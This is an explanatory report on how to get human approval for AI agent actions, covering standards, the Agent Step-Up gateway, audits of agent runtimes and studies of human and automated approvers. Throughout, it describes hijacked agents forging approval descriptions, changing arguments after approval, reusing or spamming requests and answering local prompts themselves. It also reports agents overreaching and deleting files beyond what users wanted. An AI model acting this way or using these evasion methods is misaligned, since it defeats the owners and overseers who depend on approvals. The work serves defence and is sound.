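The server must check that the person who opens the link is the one who started the request. Otherwise an attacker could start a request and trick another user into completing it, which could give the attacker access to the victim's account. The link must also not give access without a login, because a malicious host could use it to impersonate the owner.

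These rules work well if the agent can't reach the browser, but an agent on the owner's laptop may be able to control it. The specification's example of an identity check uses a session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. An agent that controls the browser would pass that check because the cookie is already there. Several other rules apply to the host, which is part of the agent's channel and may not follow them if an attacker has taken it over. For a payment, the bank's page should therefore ask for a passkey on the owner's phone. This would also protect an owner whom a compromised host had sent to a fake page, because the real bank would reject a signature made there.

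An emailed link that approves a payment with one click gives no protection, since the assistant can open it too. The bank can still notify the owner by email, as long as the decision requires the enrolled phone.

The safety of an approval button in a chat app depends on which program receives the click. If the assistant's own bot posts the button, the chat app sends the click to the assistant's host, which then reports the approval to the bank. The bank cannot verify that the owner clicked. If a separate approval service posts the button and receives the click, the assistant would need access to the owner's chat account to fake an approval. This is a reasonable choice for moderate risks, such as publishing a draft, but a chat account is usually easier to take over than a device enrolled with the bank.

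A prompt on the agent's own machine is the simplest way to ask for approval, and it can stop mistakes like the deletions in Summer Yue's inbox. It protects much less against a hijacked agent that can run commands on that machine, because the agent may be able to change the host's settings or answer the prompt itself. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), rejects local prompts as sufficient authorisation. It recommends that the agent turn the user's confirmation into a formal approval at the server that issues tokens, for example through CIBA.

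### Where the standards stand

The pieces needed for out-of-band approval exist, but as of late 2026 no finished standard combines them for agents. The most widely relevant gap is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its *Authorization* specification (2026) makes authorisation optional and bases it on OAuth 2.1, the latest version of the usual framework for giving one program limited access to another. The specification's list of supporting standards includes neither CIBA nor Rich Authorization Requests. For MCP servers that run on the agent's own machine and communicate directly with the host, it recommends taking credentials from the local environment, which is part of the agent's channel.

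MCP has a *step-up* procedure for an agent whose token is too narrow. The server refuses the call and lists the scopes the call needs, and the host then asks for a new token, usually by sending the user to a browser to approve. This could require a person's approval before the first payment. But the user approves a scope such as "make payments", not the €4,800 transfer itself. The specification also advises the host to request its earlier scopes again along with the new ones, so the agent's permissions tend to grow as it works. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the July 2026 changes to MCP authorisation as refinements of established ideas.

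The draft by Kasselman and colleagues goes further and recommends CIBA by name when an agent's request needs explicit confirmation. It also acknowledges that the client has to start the approval in CIBA, although the service may be the first to discover, partway through a task, that a person needs to confirm something. For example, a bank might find a payment suspicious only when the call arrives. It could refuse the call and wait for the assistant to send a CIBA request, but it can't start one itself under the standard. The draft says this may need further specification work. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, and a new version replaced it in September 2026, so its recommendations could still change.

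Other IETF drafts differ on how often to involve the user. Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, proposes combining several OAuth extensions and keeping evidence of the user's consent. Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose that the agent collect all the scopes it needs for a task and ask the user once. This would spare the owner many interruptions and may suit tasks whose steps are predictable and easy to undo. It is a poor way to approve payments, because the owner would have to agree before the assistant had opened the invoices. Both drafts are individual proposals, which anyone may submit to the IETF.

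The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, started a working group on agent authentication in April 2026, with its first chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Its aims include letting users give agents instructions that a service can verify, using phishing-resistant methods, and letting agents sign in for users without holding their credentials. A separate FIDO group is working on payments, starting from designs by Google and Mastercard for *mandates*, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the authentication group is developing technical extensions and best practices. In September, however, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still calling on the industry to establish open standards, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires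 open global standards* (2026).

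## Tying the approval to the exact action

Banks in the European Union already have to tie a customer's approval to one payment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this *dynamic linking*. When a customer pays online, the bank has to show them the amount and the payee. Their approval generates an authentication code specific to that amount and payee, and changing either one voids the code. The bank can accept each code only once, and it must protect the details on the customer's screen from tampering.

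The regulation does not prescribe a technique. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, has clarified that the customer's device does not have to compute the code. A bank could calculate the code from the payment details, or record on its own server which payment each code belongs to.

Dynamic linking has gaps that matter to a company with an invoice assistant. A bank may skip it for payees the customer has put on a trusted list. If the customer approves several payments together, the code covers the total and the list of payees, so on the regulation's wording it would stay valid if part of the total were shifted from one listed supplier to another. The rule also applies only to payments, while an agent may take actions that have no amount or payee, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

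Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, extend the idea to everything an agent does. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes.

A "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first condition, and a one-time code fails the second because it does not refer to any particular payment. In *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study that Kodathala and colleagues cite, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the stranger who had requested it.

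Even when an approval request reaches the owner's phone, the text describing the action may be misleading, the action's arguments may change after the owner approves, or the agent may use one approval twice.

### How Agent Step-Up works

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published Agent Step-Up (ASU), a working system that aims to prevent all of these failures. They describe the design as deliberately conventional, and none of its cryptography is new.

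ASU puts a *gateway* between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway is a program on a separate machine, where the agent cannot change it. It holds the bank credential, so the invoice assistant can pay only by sending the gateway a request. One payment works like this:

1. The assistant sends the gateway a call to pay €4,800 to the supplier's account. It can add an explanation in its own words.
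2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, *D*, which leaves out the explanation.
3. The gateway computes a *digest*, *h* = H(*D*), where H is a hash function that turns any text into a short fingerprint.
4. The gateway stores *D* and gives the assistant only an identifier for the pending request.
5. The owner opens the approval page on their phone. The gateway builds this page from *D* and sends it straight to the phone.
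6. If the owner approves, the passkey on the phone signs a challenge containing *h*, and the gateway checks the signature.
7. The assistant comes back with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the *D* that it stored.

The gateway needs a standard form because programs can write the same payment in many ways, such as with the arguments in a different order, and each version would have its own digest. The standard form also leaves fewer places to hide something in a call, because each tool has a fixed list of arguments and the gateway refuses a call that contains an unknown argument or more than one amount. *D* also records the user, the session, the agent and an expiry time, so an approval from one session does not work in another.

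The hash function is SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The phone signs a challenge, *c*, that combines the digest with some other values:

*c* = H(*label*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

Here *label* is a fixed text that marks the signature as an ASU approval, *id* identifies the request, and *n* is a random value that the gateway uses once. The last value, *g*, is the digest of any standing permission that the owner grants at the same time, or empty if there is none. A different payment has a different *h* and therefore a different *c*, so a signature for one payment is not valid for another.

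With ASU, unlike an ordinary passkey login, the signature covers the payment details, so anyone with the owner's public key and the details of the request can check later what the phone signed. CIBA with structured payment details does not allow this check, because it gives the host a token rather than the owner's signature over the details. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft from August, proposes a common format for signed approvals of single actions, which other organisations could check outside the system that produced them.

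The extra work takes the gateway very little time. In tests on a laptop, it took about 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and about the same again to verify the passkey. These figures exclude network delays and the time the owner takes to decide.

### A payee that changes after approval

Suppose the owner has approved a payment of €4,800 to the supplier, and then an attacker who wants to send the money to another account takes control of the assistant. The last row of the table covers an attacker who took control before the assistant asked for approval.

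| What the hijacked assistant does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sends the payment again with the stranger's account number | The new digest does not match *h*, so the gateway returns an error and pays nobody |
| Sends only the identifier | The gateway pays the supplier, because it executes the stored *D* |
| Sends the identifier a second time | The gateway refuses, because the approval has already been used |
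| Asks for approval to pay the stranger, and describes the stranger as the supplier | The phone shows the stranger's account number, and the owner has to notice it |

The owner's attention makes no difference in the first three cases but is the only protection in the last, and few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. ASU helps a little by marking new recipients on the screen.

Binding can also block a legitimate change. If the supplier moves to another bank after the owner has approved the payment, the assistant has to ask for approval again, which is a minor inconvenience for an invoice.

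As with CIBA, none of this helps if the assistant still has an old bank token that it can use instead.

### Building the screen from the call

In one of Kodathala and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, sends the email but also blind-copies the attacker. It truthfully describes everything except the blind copy.

If the agent writes the approval request, it mentions the report, the boss and the subject line, and nothing looks wrong. ASU instead uses a *trusted display*, a screen that trusted code generates from the actual call. The title lists both recipients, and a warning below it gives the number of recipients. The agent's explanation appears at the bottom, under a label that marks it as untrusted and warns that it may be false.

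Kodathala and colleagues gave both versions to fifteen language models acting as approvers. All fifteen approved the agent's version and refused ASU's. One approved the agent's version because "The action matches the user's request exactly", then refused the same email on ASU's screen because of the extra recipient.

An approval screen built from the real call can still mislead the owner, because the agent chooses much of what the call contains. ASU therefore makes invisible characters visible and shortens very long values, with a control to show the rest. It also shows the agent's argument names in a separate part of the screen, so the agent cannot make one look like a label from the gateway. Two different calls must never produce the same screen, because the owner could not tell them apart.

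### Three assumptions behind the proof

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on a model of a security protocol and can prove that the model allows none. The attacker in their model controls the agent, writes every call and explanation, and sees every signature. Tamarin proved that a call runs only if the owner has already approved that exact call, however many sessions take place. It also proved that each approval leads to at most one execution.

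The single-use result needs no further assumptions. The result about exact calls needs three:

- The owner decides from the details that the gateway displays and not from the agent's explanation. Without this assumption, an agent could describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to a friend. The phone would sign the digest of the real payment, but the owner would have agreed to something else.
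- Only the owner can enrol the first passkey. ASU requires a one-time enrolment token that reaches the owner outside the agent's channel.
- The approval page is honest. A passkey signs a challenge without displaying it, so a dishonest page could show the owner one payment while the phone signs another.

When Kodathala and colleagues removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found the attack they expected. They also modelled a version in which the agent writes the text on the owner's phone. The phone still signed the correct digest, but this no longer guaranteed that the owner had approved the action. Binding an approval to a call is therefore not enough if the agent writes the description the owner reads.

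The gateway serves the page, so the agent cannot break the assumption about the page unless it takes over the gateway. But the company has to trust whoever runs the gateway. In a dispute, the signature proves that the owner's phone signed a particular digest, but not what the owner saw.

The proof applies to a model of the protocol, not to the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of code, which may contain bugs. For instance, the model assumes that different calls always produce different screens, but only automated tests check that the code does this.

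### Forged descriptions and simulated approvers

The experiments compared nine ways of asking for approval, all running in the same gateway. Programs played the approver, with no human participants, and a mock ledger recorded whether each attack succeeded.

One set of scripted attacks took place after approval. Attacks that changed the arguments or reused an approval succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, but never against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues expected this, because an approval that names one action cannot authorise another. The result confirms that the software works as designed, but it is little evidence of how ASU would cope with attacks nobody has scripted.

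A harder test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with prompt injections. The test replayed 609 combinations on the assumption that the injection had already worked, so the agent requested the attacker's action and described it as the one the user wanted. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Agent-written card | ASU's display | ASU's display without the agent's explanation |
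|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what is on the card with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it is visible | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The remaining 3% were actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The 95% intervals are wide, at 42% to 65% for the agent-written card and 0% to 11% for ASU, because the combinations came from only 26 different injections.

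The approver in the top row is better than any person because it compares the whole card with the one the task should have produced and never gets tired. So 3% is the best result the display allows, and a busy owner would probably do worse. The bottom row shows how much worse the result could get if the owner reads only the agent's explanation and ignores the accurate details above it. This is a good reason to leave the explanation off the screen for payments.

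Kodathala and colleagues also tried a screen that showed only the payee and the amount, the two details that European banks must show. This time the agent described its actions honestly, and the researchers assumed how often the approver would miss certain differences. The approver let through 20% of attacks with the short screen and 6% with the full one. An injected email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient, and the short screen showed neither. The payee and amount may be enough for a bank transfer, but the screen needs to show different details for other actions.

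### Language models as approvers

Some companies already have a model review an agent's actions in place of a person, as Anthropic does with auto mode. Kodathala and colleagues therefore tested fifteen models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. Each model judged every request in three versions, four times each: the agent's description alone, ASU's full display, and the display without the agent's explanation.

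The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw only the description and 98% when they saw ASU's display. Every model improved, including the strong ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 30% to 100% and Gemini 4 Argon from 52% to 100%. The models never caught a hidden recipient from the description, because the description did not include it. Unlike the gullible simulated approver, they did about equally well whether or not the agent's explanation was on the screen.

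The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the display, up from none when shown the description. Most of these refusals were an artefact of the test. Kodathala and colleagues had used placeholders for the text of emails and uploads to avoid using real messages. The display showed the placeholders but the agent's description did not mention them, and many models objected that the email did not contain the report. They gave this reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%.

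The same artefact might have inflated the 98%, since a model could have refused an attack only because of the placeholder. But the models would still have caught 92% even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss. A larger worry is that the attacks were few and written by hand, so they may not resemble what a determined attacker would try.

The models did worst on the display when the attacker had swapped in a plausible value, such as an account number with two digits transposed, and caught 88% of these cases. A display can show the account number that the payment will go to, but the approver still has to know whether it is right. For the invoice assistant, the gateway would help the owner by comparing the number with the supplier's record and showing any difference.

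A hijacked agent can also keep sending requests until one is approved. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks out an agent after three refusals. Without these limits, an agent that sent a stream of different requests always got one approved by a simulated approver who sometimes made mistakes. With them, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, because each new request gave the approver another chance to err.

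### What the second device adds

One of the nine designs showed ASU's trusted display on the agent's own machine, with no phone and no signature. It did just as well as ASU in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of the 140 comparisons from the scripted attacks, so ASU's second device added no measurable benefit.

The other three comparisons differed for a reason unrelated to the phone. ASU lets the owner tick "allow similar" to grant a standing permission, and the version on the agent's machine did not have this option. When the attacker tried to use such a permission for a new recipient, the option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for an approver who read the screen but occasionally made errors, because ASU never extends a permission to a new recipient. For an approver who often tapped without reading, the option raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless tap could approve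 several later actions.

The test could not have shown a benefit from the phone, because the simulated attacker controlled the agent's calls and text but never changed what the machine displayed or pressed the button itself. Under those conditions, a trustworthy screen on the laptop is as good as one on the phone.

The case for the phone depends on attacks that the experiment left out, in which the agent alters the laptop's screen or answers the prompt itself. The phone also holds the passkey that signs the approval, which matters if the company later has to prove that the owner agreed. Both reasons apply to an invoice assistant that moves real money. For an agent that drafts documents on a well-isolated machine, an accurate prompt on that machine may be enough.

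### How ten agent runtimes handle approval

Most developers will use the approval feature of a *runtime*, a software library that runs the agent and its tools, rather than build something like ASU. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They tested nine with a stand-in for the model and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, had no approval feature. Some of the others had two, so the results count features rather than runtimes.

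| What the audit checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the approved call stays the same until it runs | Yes in 3 of 8 features, partly in 1, no in 4 |
| Whether an approval works only once | Yes in 2 features; in 5 others it works again if someone restores an earlier saved state |
| Whether the runtime limits the number of pending requests | No in all 7 features |
| Whether an outsider could verify the approval from a signed record | No in any runtime, judging by their interfaces |

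Three features kept the call fixed: those of the OpenAI Agents SDK and MCP's Python library, and AutoGen's approval for running code. Google's ADK resisted changes from someone resuming a paused run, but not from someone who could edit its stored data. Features in LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI let the arguments change after approval. An earlier report had described this problem in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and the audit found it again in 3.1.3, the newest version tested.

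These failures are serious, but not every prompt injection can exploit them. To change the arguments, an attacker needs access beyond the model's tool calls, such as the ability to resume a paused run or edit its saved history. A hijacked agent that can run commands on its host might have that access. The approval code in these runtimes generally runs in the same process as the agent, so Kodathala and colleagues assumed the agent could reach all of it and did not test this separately.

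Even if the call stays fixed, the approval screen may describe it inaccurately. MCP's Python library keeps the arguments on the server, but its form mode passes on whatever message the server has written. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went through when the user accepted. OpenClaw was the only runtime with a ready-made approval screen that reveals invisible characters and limits the length of the text.

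The audit describes what a developer gets by default, and a careful team could fix several of these problems in its own code. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are proprietary. New releases may already have changed some of the results.

### Microsoft's design and the Verifiable Action Card

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an open-source toolkit for controlling agents, with approval workflows that can require several people to agree. Microsoft's *Tutorial 38* explains the basic procedure, in which the toolkit pauses the agent before a risky action such as a large transfer, notifies a person, and resumes or refuses the action depending on the answer. In June the project adopted ADR 0030, a more precise design that ties the answer to one action.

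According to Kodathala and colleagues, ADR 0030 uses much the same method as ASU. The toolkit puts the action into a standard form, computes a digest, and uses up the approval when the action runs. It does not accept a language model's output where a policy requires a person. It also *fails closed*, blocking the action if a check goes wrong. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* list the same principle for errors in evaluating a policy.

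Kodathala and colleagues called it the strongest outside design they tested. Their attempts to change the arguments after approval and to reuse an approval both failed. They found two weaknesses. The toolkit writes some decimal numbers in a way that a checking program in another language might not reproduce, which could block a genuine action but would not let a false one through. It also accepted 50 pending requests, because the design leaves limits on their number to the company that uses it.

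The design also leaves the company to decide how to build the approval screen and how requests reach the owner. A company could adopt ADR 0030 and still show the owner a summary the agent wrote, which would leave the company open to forged descriptions like those in the AgentDojo test.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) covers a different setting, in which an agent clicks and types in a web browser where the user is already logged in. These clicks and keystrokes are not structured tool calls that can be put into standard form. The page's author also chooses the button labels, so a button marked "Save draft" may send money.

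The system ignores the button's label and reads the form behind it, including its destination, recipient and amount. It checks whether the user's instruction mentioned that recipient and amount, then shows the details in the browser's own interface, which the page cannot alter. It refuses by default. If the user approves, the system records the recipient and amount and compares them with the outgoing request. If the page has changed either one since then, the system stops the request.

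| | ASU | Microsoft's ADR 0030 | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must match the approval | The whole call | The whole action | Recipient and amount |
| What produces the screen | The gateway | The company's own software | The browser |
| Where the owner answers | On a phone | Wherever the company chooses | On the agent's machine |
| Owner's signature over the action | Yes | No | No |

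Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, in 293 trials with several models. With no confirmation, 78% of attacks succeeded. An ordinary confirmation that repeated the button's label only reduced this to 72%. With the card, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without any confirmation.

The drop from 72% to zero probably overstates what an accurate screen achieves by itself. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the accuracy of the information, but the card also displayed a risk warning, which the ordinary confirmation lacked, and their simulated user refused every action that carried a warning. The zero therefore shows that the system flagged every attack that reached it. Real users sometimes ignore warnings, and the system can miss an attack or flag a legitimate payment because it uses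 text matching to decide whether the user mentioned a recipient.

The card also depends on the user's computer being trustworthy. That is reasonable if an attacker controls only the web page, and the card saves the user from reaching for a phone. The card would be a poor choice for an invoice assistant that can run commands on the same computer.

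## How well people and automated reviewers judge requests

Even when the owner's phone correctly shows that a redirected payment is going to a stranger's account number, the owner still has to notice that something is wrong. Kodathala and colleagues tested simulated approvers and set their error rates in advance. Three studies published since August 2026 measured what real people do, with mostly discouraging results.

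### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic published the largest of these studies in August, in the announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

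The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so they were less useful where the classifier had failed. The 5% figure is based on only six refusals, but it gives little support to the idea that a person will catch what an automated reviewer misses.

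Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The fall is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to them. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the rest, which could explain some of the fall. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue is only part of the problem, and showing people fewer prompts of the same kind would probably not be enough.

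The study cannot show how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. The testers' own files were not at risk, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. But they may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The comparison with auto mode is stronger evidence because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands, but it covers only clearly dangerous ones. Willison agrees that constant prompts do not make people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

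### Approval in real projects

In Anthropic's usage data, which come from people doing their own work, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts concern routine commands that an attentive user would also approve, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with a request when it describes a whole piece of work. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rate does not show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

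Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not explain what would happen, for example because it named a script without showing what the script did.

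Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures exclude sessions that were never flagged. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

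Reviewers of AI-written code also become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten *pull requests* (proposed code changes) from AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

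Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient generally. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly and do not claim to have proved that habit was the cause.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about how they handle permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, facing a three-hour deadline, said they would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

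About three quarters (76.6%) of the same people said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, while 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data. These answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers suggest that people may overstate how careful they are. Still, the answers suggest that people can review requests with some care if the system shows them only those that need it.

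### Rules that mostly said "ask"

One way to reduce fatigue is to let people decide in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent that proposed 18 actions during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

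One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group began by setting standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach blocked in total |
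|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval (34 people) | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Model review with referral (44 people) | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Standing rules (35 people) | 11 | 67% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than model review. The difference from model review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

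The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask" rules, which only postpone the decision to a prompt. Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133.

The group that set rules blocked less overreach because its members approved actions more often when prompted. If they had approved prompted actions as often as the case-by-case group did, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, almost the same as that group, so the rules themselves did no harm. Some cautious people had chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts. This cannot explain why the group blocked less in total, because "never" rules counted as blocks. Participants may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did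 not collect their reasons.

All the requests for private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable for people who did not know what the agent would request, but it meant they had to decide again later, and they did not always stick to their earlier views. In 56 cases, participants with an "ask" rule were prompted to approve an action that they had said before the simulation the agent should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

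The simulation had no real consequences, and some of the overreach was mild. In the case-by-case group, 88% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the standing-rules group, but the result was similar without them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so a company cannot judge its approval system by how in control its users feel.

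### A permitted step in a forbidden sequence

A person can read a request carefully and still approve something they had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice assistant. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

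This request looks normal because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. Tying the approval to the exact call would not help, because that call sends the forbidden data. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the attachment to the step that created it and to the user's original restriction.

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen that makes this connection. A trusted program records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks what went into each file. A new file inherits the history of every file the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied only part of each. The screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact transfer, and a statement of their combined effect, which is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind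 that statement, but has to decide whether the transfer breaks the restriction.

Eighty volunteers tried one of four screens, with 20 people on each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
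| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked into an account of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Adding information accounted for 22.5 points of the fall, and organising the same information around consequences accounted for the other 8.3, or 7.9 after adjustment. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the benefit of organising the information this way is plausible but unproven.

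Decisions also took about twice as long with the linked account as with the short description, and volunteers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The linked account did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each of the last two screens. The study assumed that the account was always correct. In a separate test, the tracking program detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so in practice a reviewer would sometimes receive an incomplete account and might trust it.

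*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line.

### Why the three studies' rates differ

| Study and condition | How common bad requests were | What the person read | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, manual approval | One in a whole session | A command | 13.6% |
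| Yan, case-by-case approval | 7 of 18 | A plain-language description | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked account | 6 of 12 | The consequences, with evidence | 76% |

Anthropic's testers had good reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless, because all the earlier ones had been. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were malicious, so a volunteer who stayed suspicious was often right. The volunteers also only had to review requests, while each prompt interrupted Anthropic's testers during a coding task.

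The studies also counted different things as bad. Anthropic counted commands that were dangerous in themselves, while Yan counted actions outside the assigned task, some of which a participant might have welcomed. Hossain and colleagues counted violations of a restriction that was shown on only two of their four screens. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the results, and averaging their rates would be meaningless.

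An invoice assistant combines features of all three. Fraudulent payments would be rare, as in Anthropic's study, but the owner would read each request on a separate screen and have real money at stake. The owner's catch rate is unknown, so a company should not assume it will match the 76% that volunteers caught when every other request was malicious.

### How automated reviewers work

In auto mode, fixed rules first allow actions that are unlikely to do harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, and the classifier judges the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an earlier version gave the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. That version left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also left out the results of tool calls, where prompt injections usually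 arrive.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

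In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar system. It works in a *sandbox*, an isolated area where it can do little damage, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the system's effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have required a person's approval under the manual system. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

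In tests with synthetic cases, the automated reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own testers misled it into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results than the companies' own tests. In November, the researchers tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say whose. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the reviewer approved the agent's proposal to delete someone else's.

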